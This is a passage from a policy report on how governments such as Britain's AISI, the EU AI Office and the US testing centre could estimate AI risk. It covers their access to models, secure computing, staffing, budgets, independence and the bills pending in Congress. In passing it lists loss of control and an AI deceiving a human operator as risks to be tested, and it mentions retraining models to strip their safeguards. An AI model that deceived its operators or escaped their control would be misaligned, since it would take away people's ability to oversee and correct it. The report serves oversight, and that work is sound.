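Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs the Center for AI Security Research, which studies how attackers could manipulate AI systems. The centre's partners include the Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its researchers use a tool called Lantern to examine such attacks interactively. A second tool, Photon, is meant to test large numbers of models on the laboratory's powerful computers. The centre's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*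 that human assessors need months for work that an agency may want done in one month. Lantern and Photon test safeguards, as Livermore's Mjölnir testbed does.

### Britain and the European Union

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Its work covers more kinds of harm than the American tests do. Besides weapons, hacking and loss of control, it studies how AI affects users, for instance through randomised trials on emotional dependence.

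Some of AISI's findings describe exposure, meaning how many people or systems a hazard could reach. More than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. AISI has also found that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Estimating risk requires exposure data as much as test scores, but public bodies collect much less of it.

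Most of AISI's published work still measures capability. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40 percent. AISI says that its trends report is not a forecast and that its tests don't capture everything that determines a model's real-world effects.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. In 2025 the Commission invited bids from contractors to help with risk modelling and tests for several dangers, including cyberattacks and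 loss of control.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is closer to a risk estimate than anything in the American order. Under the code of practice, developers send the EU's AI Office reports that include estimates of both, so the office may hold probabilities that the public can't see. These would be the developers' own figures and might not be comparable with one another.

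### Published probabilities

None of the main outputs described so far is a risk estimate:

| Output | Public body | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber tests | NSA | Capability test |
| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST | Capability test |
| DeepSeek evaluation | CAISSI | Capability test and test of safeguards |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Los Alamos | Capability test (uplift) |
| Classifier for nuclear conversations | NNSA, with Anthropic | Test of safeguards |
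| Lantern and Mjölnir | Oak Ridge and Livermore | Test of safeguards |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AISI | Capability test and test of safeguards |

No government appears to have published a numerical probability that AI will cause a specified harm of a given size within a given period, though classified estimates may exist. RAND covered a similar subject in an assessment that the US Congress ordered, but declined to give a figure for AI.

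British intelligence analysts have published estimates of AI risk in words that stand for probability ranges on a standard scale. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, judged that AI would "almost certainly" (at least 95 percent) increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In May 2025 it judged there was a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 percent) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up.

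These judgements include a probability and a period but not the size of the harm. For the electricity operator, the first judgement would be correct whether attempts rose from 0.2 a year to 0.21 or to 2. The operator might ignore the smaller increase, but the larger one would multiply its risk by ten even if nothing else changed.

Britain's National Risk Register rates cyberattacks on infrastructure for both likelihood and impact, but the ratings are for absolute risk and don't separate the part that AI adds. The government treats AI itself as a long-term "chronic" risk, which it describes without rating its likelihood. If the science advisers who report to the Super Intelligence Force gave even rough ranges for a few defined harms, they could be the first in any government to publish an estimate of this kind.

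## The access, staff, money and independence the work requires

A public body estimating the chance of one defined harm, such as the long power cut, would need evidence from companies and intelligence agencies, staff who could interpret it, steady funding, and protection from pressure to change its answer. The US government already has much of this, but it is spread across several institutions. CAISI deals with the developers, the NSA and other agencies know about attackers, and the national laboratories have risk analysts and secure buildings.

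### Access to models and records

For the electricity operator, an analyst would want five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it helps to estimate | Present access |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models before release | Developers | Entry, spread and disruption | Voluntary, for up to 30 days under the 2026 executive order |
| Versions without safeguards | Developers | The same steps, for attackers with a stolen or modified model | Developers decide case by case |
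| Usage logs and incident reports | Developers | Attempts | Voluntary; the Super Intelligence Force plans a warning system |
| Intelligence on hostile groups | Intelligence agencies | Attempts and choice of target | Only people with clearances |
| Records of intrusions | Utilities and security firms | Entry and spread | Patchy, because many victims stay silent |

The number of attempts was the largest uncertainty in the operator's estimate, and testers can't reduce it much by examining models for longer. Usage logs would help more, because they show how often people try to misuse a model. The executive order mostly covers early access to models, but the logs may be more useful for this scenario.

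Logs also contain customers' private conversations. Instead of sharing the logs, a developer could answer set questions, such as how many accounts it checked and how many it suspended for planning attacks on industrial equipment. The agency would then depend on the developer's count, so it would need the right to inspect a sample of the logs.

Developers may also worry that rivals or journalists could obtain their data through a public-records request. Agencies can already withhold confidential business information, but they decide case by case and a requester can sue. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the think tank IAPS's summary of a longer proposal, recommends a specific exemption for sensitive commercial information held by the testing centre. The exemption would need narrow wording, or officials could use it to withhold the centre's own findings.

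### Secure computing

Some tests require access to a model's weights, such as retraining the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or examining its internal activity while it answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that such work needs 128 to 512 advanced AI chips. The larger number is about 3 percent of the number Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

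Protecting the chips is much harder than buying them, because a foreign government might try to steal the model weights. The proposal calls for an isolated facility at "Security Level 5", the highest level in a RAND scheme for protecting weights. It cites researchers who think no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough. It concludes that without such a facility, the centre could not hold the weights safely and its evaluations would be much worse.

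The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, also can't originate some top-secret computing work, so IAPS proposes that the centre use Energy or Defense Department facilities. The best location for a test depends on which secret is harder to move. When a test covers a model's nuclear knowledge, the questions are secret, so it makes sense to bring the model into a classified setting, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with Claude. For most cyber tests, the evaluators could work at the developer's offices and leave the weights where they are.

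### Staff

Few people know both AI and a weapons or cyber field well, so an agency would have to assemble mixed teams. Jackson and colleagues add that the people with specialist knowledge are often not the ones who understand the whole chain of events. For the power cut, the team might include a grid engineer, an investigator of past intrusions, an AI tester, an intelligence analyst, and a risk analyst who can build the event tree and question the others properly.

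Planners can easily overlook risk analysts when staffing a centre. The federation's proposal would give the centre 80 to 150 technical staff. It allots 40 to 60 percent of all staff to technical research, 25 to 35 percent to security work, and 10 to 15 percent to policy and strategy, which includes risk assessment, leadership and relations with other agencies. A centre with that balance would test models well but might produce few risk estimates.

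Pay is another obstacle. Ordinary federal salaries top out just under $200,000 a year, and experienced researchers can earn several times that at an AI developer. The proposal recommends faster hiring, higher pay scales for senior scientists and retention bonuses. The contractor-run national laboratories already set pay outside the civil service scale, though they can't match the developers either.

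A top-secret clearance can take most of a year, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who can't normally get one. An agency could partly avoid these problems by having uncleared staff design the tests and the event tree, and a small cleared group fill in the secret values.

The laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. Very few of them work on AI risk, and those who understand AI are in demand elsewhere in the department. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reports that the department is already deploying AI agents across its laboratories. Its researchers will therefore learn a good deal about how agents behave, and some could spend a year or two with a risk team. Federal law already lets agencies borrow staff from universities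 and federally funded research centres.

### Money

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The federation's proposal supplies most of the other figures for comparison:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, per year | $10 million |
| Britain's AISI, per year | About $80 million |
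| Proposed enlarged centre, per year | $67–155 million |
| Proposed enlarged centre, setup | $155–275 million |
| Running Oak Ridge's main computing facility, per year | $200–300 million |
| Building a typical Energy Department supercomputing facility | $400–600 million |

CAISSI's yearly budget would pay to run the Oak Ridge computers for about two weeks. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, which is 32,000 times CAISSI's budget.

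The cost of a testing centre's methods is a better guide to the money it needs than the industry's spending, because evaluating a model costs much less than building one. The Reactor Safety Study cost $4 million, or roughly $25 million in today's money, which is two and a half years of CAISI's budget. A large laboratory trial could take up to 136,000 hours of participants' time, which would cost $3.4 million at an illustrative wage of $25 an hour.

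A modest programme could still be affordable. Building an event tree and running an expert panel for one harm would take a few dozen people part of a year. Large trials and secure computing are expensive, but the laboratories already own much of the equipment for both.

### Independence from the White House

CAISI has had no stable leadership in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

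The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems behave, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST did release the centre's draft guidance on uplift in late November, but guidance on how to run a trial doesn't embarrass anyone, because it doesn't name a company's product as an evaluation does.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

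Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A link to the White House helps with testing, because the White House can settle disputes between agencies and persuade a reluctant developer to hand over a model. But the link is mostly a disadvantage when publishing a risk estimate, because readers would wonder whether a low figure reflected the evidence or the administration's wish to promote the industry.

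Fixed publication dates would help. Federal statistical agencies announce in advance when they will release economic figures, so officials can't quietly delay bad figures. But fixed dates can't protect the people who produce the numbers. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report.

For the classified cyber tests, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. If the threshold were too high, for instance, the government would treat a dangerous model as an ordinary one, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

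### The Energy Department's conflict of interest

The Energy Department has the staff and computers for risk estimation, but it is also one of the government's main promoters of AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, a programme Trump created in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions in the first year, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from the mission's partners, which is 250 times CAISI's yearly budget. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to work with the department on the mission.

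A department that depends on developers for tools has a reason to avoid offending them. It would also look foolish if it told scientists to use AI agents everywhere and then published a high estimate of the risk from agents. These pressures could lead even managers acting in good faith to give the risk team fewer computing hours or ask it for another review before publication.

The mission could also improve the estimates. Its GridFM 2.0 project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. The simulations are intended for grid planning, but they could also show which combinations of failed substations cause the longest power cuts.

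Congress has dealt with this conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law abolished it. That law gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave the laboratories and most of the research to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The new commission still hired the laboratories, including Sandia, which worked on NUREG-1150. The commission chose the questions for that study and published the answers. The same arrangement could work for AI, with laboratory staff doing the analysis and an agency outside the Energy Department commissioning and publishing it.

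### Outside assessors or a larger testing centre

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors of the cyber standard. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, which would limit the cost. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for the government.

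The federation notes that these centres don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. But the government funds them, and the NSA, part of the Defense Department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. That centre would be checking its own sponsor's work. The other candidates are somewhat further removed, and a laboratory that works for a different department would be even further. Outside assessors could also slow a review that may last only 30 days, unless they check the standard in advance and examine only borderline models during the review.

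The proposal to enlarge CAISSI would give one centre most of the work. Besides testing models, it would do safety research and warn the president and the National Security Council about urgent dangers. Its director would become their principal adviser on AI risks. Congress would authorise the centre for five years, the Government Accountability Office would review it after three, and the National Academies would check its scientific work.

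This design works well for emergencies, because testers could warn the president within hours. It works less well for public estimates, because a presidential adviser can't easily publish figures that contradict the president. The memo recommends that the White House study whether the centre also needs legal powers, such as a right to demand evidence after an accident, which the National Transportation Safety Board has. Without such powers, the centre could not get records that a developer refused to share, even with a larger budget.

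### An evaluation programme at the Energy Department

The 2024 bill would have had the Energy Department evaluate and reduce AI risks as part of a much larger effort to develop AI for science and security. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, and it called for at least 500 new researchers. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

The bill reserved at least $240 million a year for eight research centres and another $240 million for training, but set no minimum for the risk programme. It also defined the risks as abilities of AI, such as helping to generate nuclear weapons information or deceiving a human operator. Under that definition, the department could have tested for these abilities without ever estimating how likely any harm was.

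Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter programme in September 2025, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in testing at the Energy Department before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. Testers would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and use by hostile groups. The bill therefore comes unusually close to mandating risk estimation, but it would place the work in the department with the strongest interest in using AI. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

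### The bills pending in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills that would instead put a regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
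| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to improve access, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give developers a reason to estimate those risks themselves. The testing centre could limit how fast a company's models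 gain capabilities.

Embedding evaluators in companies takes a lot of staff. A team of ten at each of the six companies that signed the September accord would require 60 people, which is most of the lower staffing figure in the federation's proposal. Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may also come to share their views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, moves them to a different site after at most seven years.

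Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, likewise called for truly independent monitors inside AI companies. The senator's MONITOR Act relies on outside organisations for testing. These could grow faster than a government office, but their independence would depend on who picks and pays them. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as one way to keep developers from choosing lenient ones. This matters now because the Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

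The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the July version set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Keeping the state laws matters for risk estimates because California and New York require incident reports that no federal law yet requires.

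A regulator with the power to block a model would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the law doesn't set a risk threshold or require a risk estimate, officials will probably rely on capability tests.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though emergency powers would start almost immediately. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold in 18 months, so an agency that waited for the law to take effect before hiring analysts would start far behind.

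None of the bills is close to passing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Levels of disclosure

A detailed risk estimate could help an attacker as well as the electricity operator. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured several levels of disclosure. They thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

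For the power cut, anyone could see the definition of the harm, the period, the baseline, the four steps and the final range. Utilities and their regulators could also see which barriers were weakest. Only cleared staff would see probabilities for named groups and details of unrepaired flaws.

The public couldn't recalculate the result from the published version, so reviewers with security clearances from outside the agency would have to check it. They should be free to say publicly whether they agree with it. The agency should also announce each estimate when work on it begins, so that people would know it existed even if officials later withheld the result.

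### Protection for people who report risks

Some evidence will reach the government only if an employee decides to report it. Egan and colleagues want Congress to strengthen legal protection for AI whistleblowers. Many existing laws protect people who report a crime or a broken rule, but a developer may ignore a serious risk without committing a crime or breaking a rule. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees responsible for handling safety risks when they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

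Organisations that disclose a danger in good faith need protection too. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could stop courts from using a developer's prompt report against it, while leaving the developer liable for the harm.

### Comparing several teams' estimates

An agency can reduce the influence of any one sponsor by paying several teams to estimate the same harm. Governments bargain over the main summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and approve it line by line. A body for AI risk could avoid such bargaining by publishing every team's estimate and explaining why they differ, instead of seeking a consensus.

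The national laboratories have some practice at this, because Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's assessments of nuclear weapons. For the power cut, one laboratory, a university group and a non-profit could each produce an estimate. At least one team should have a sponsor outside the Energy Department.

Workshop participants expected broad membership to make the body more legitimate, but also to make agreement harder and give interested parties more chances to apply pressure. They thought a small group of specialists could work faster but might struggle to win trust or obtain information. Since major new models appear every few months, a small group seems better for regular updates, and a broader panel could review its methods once a year.
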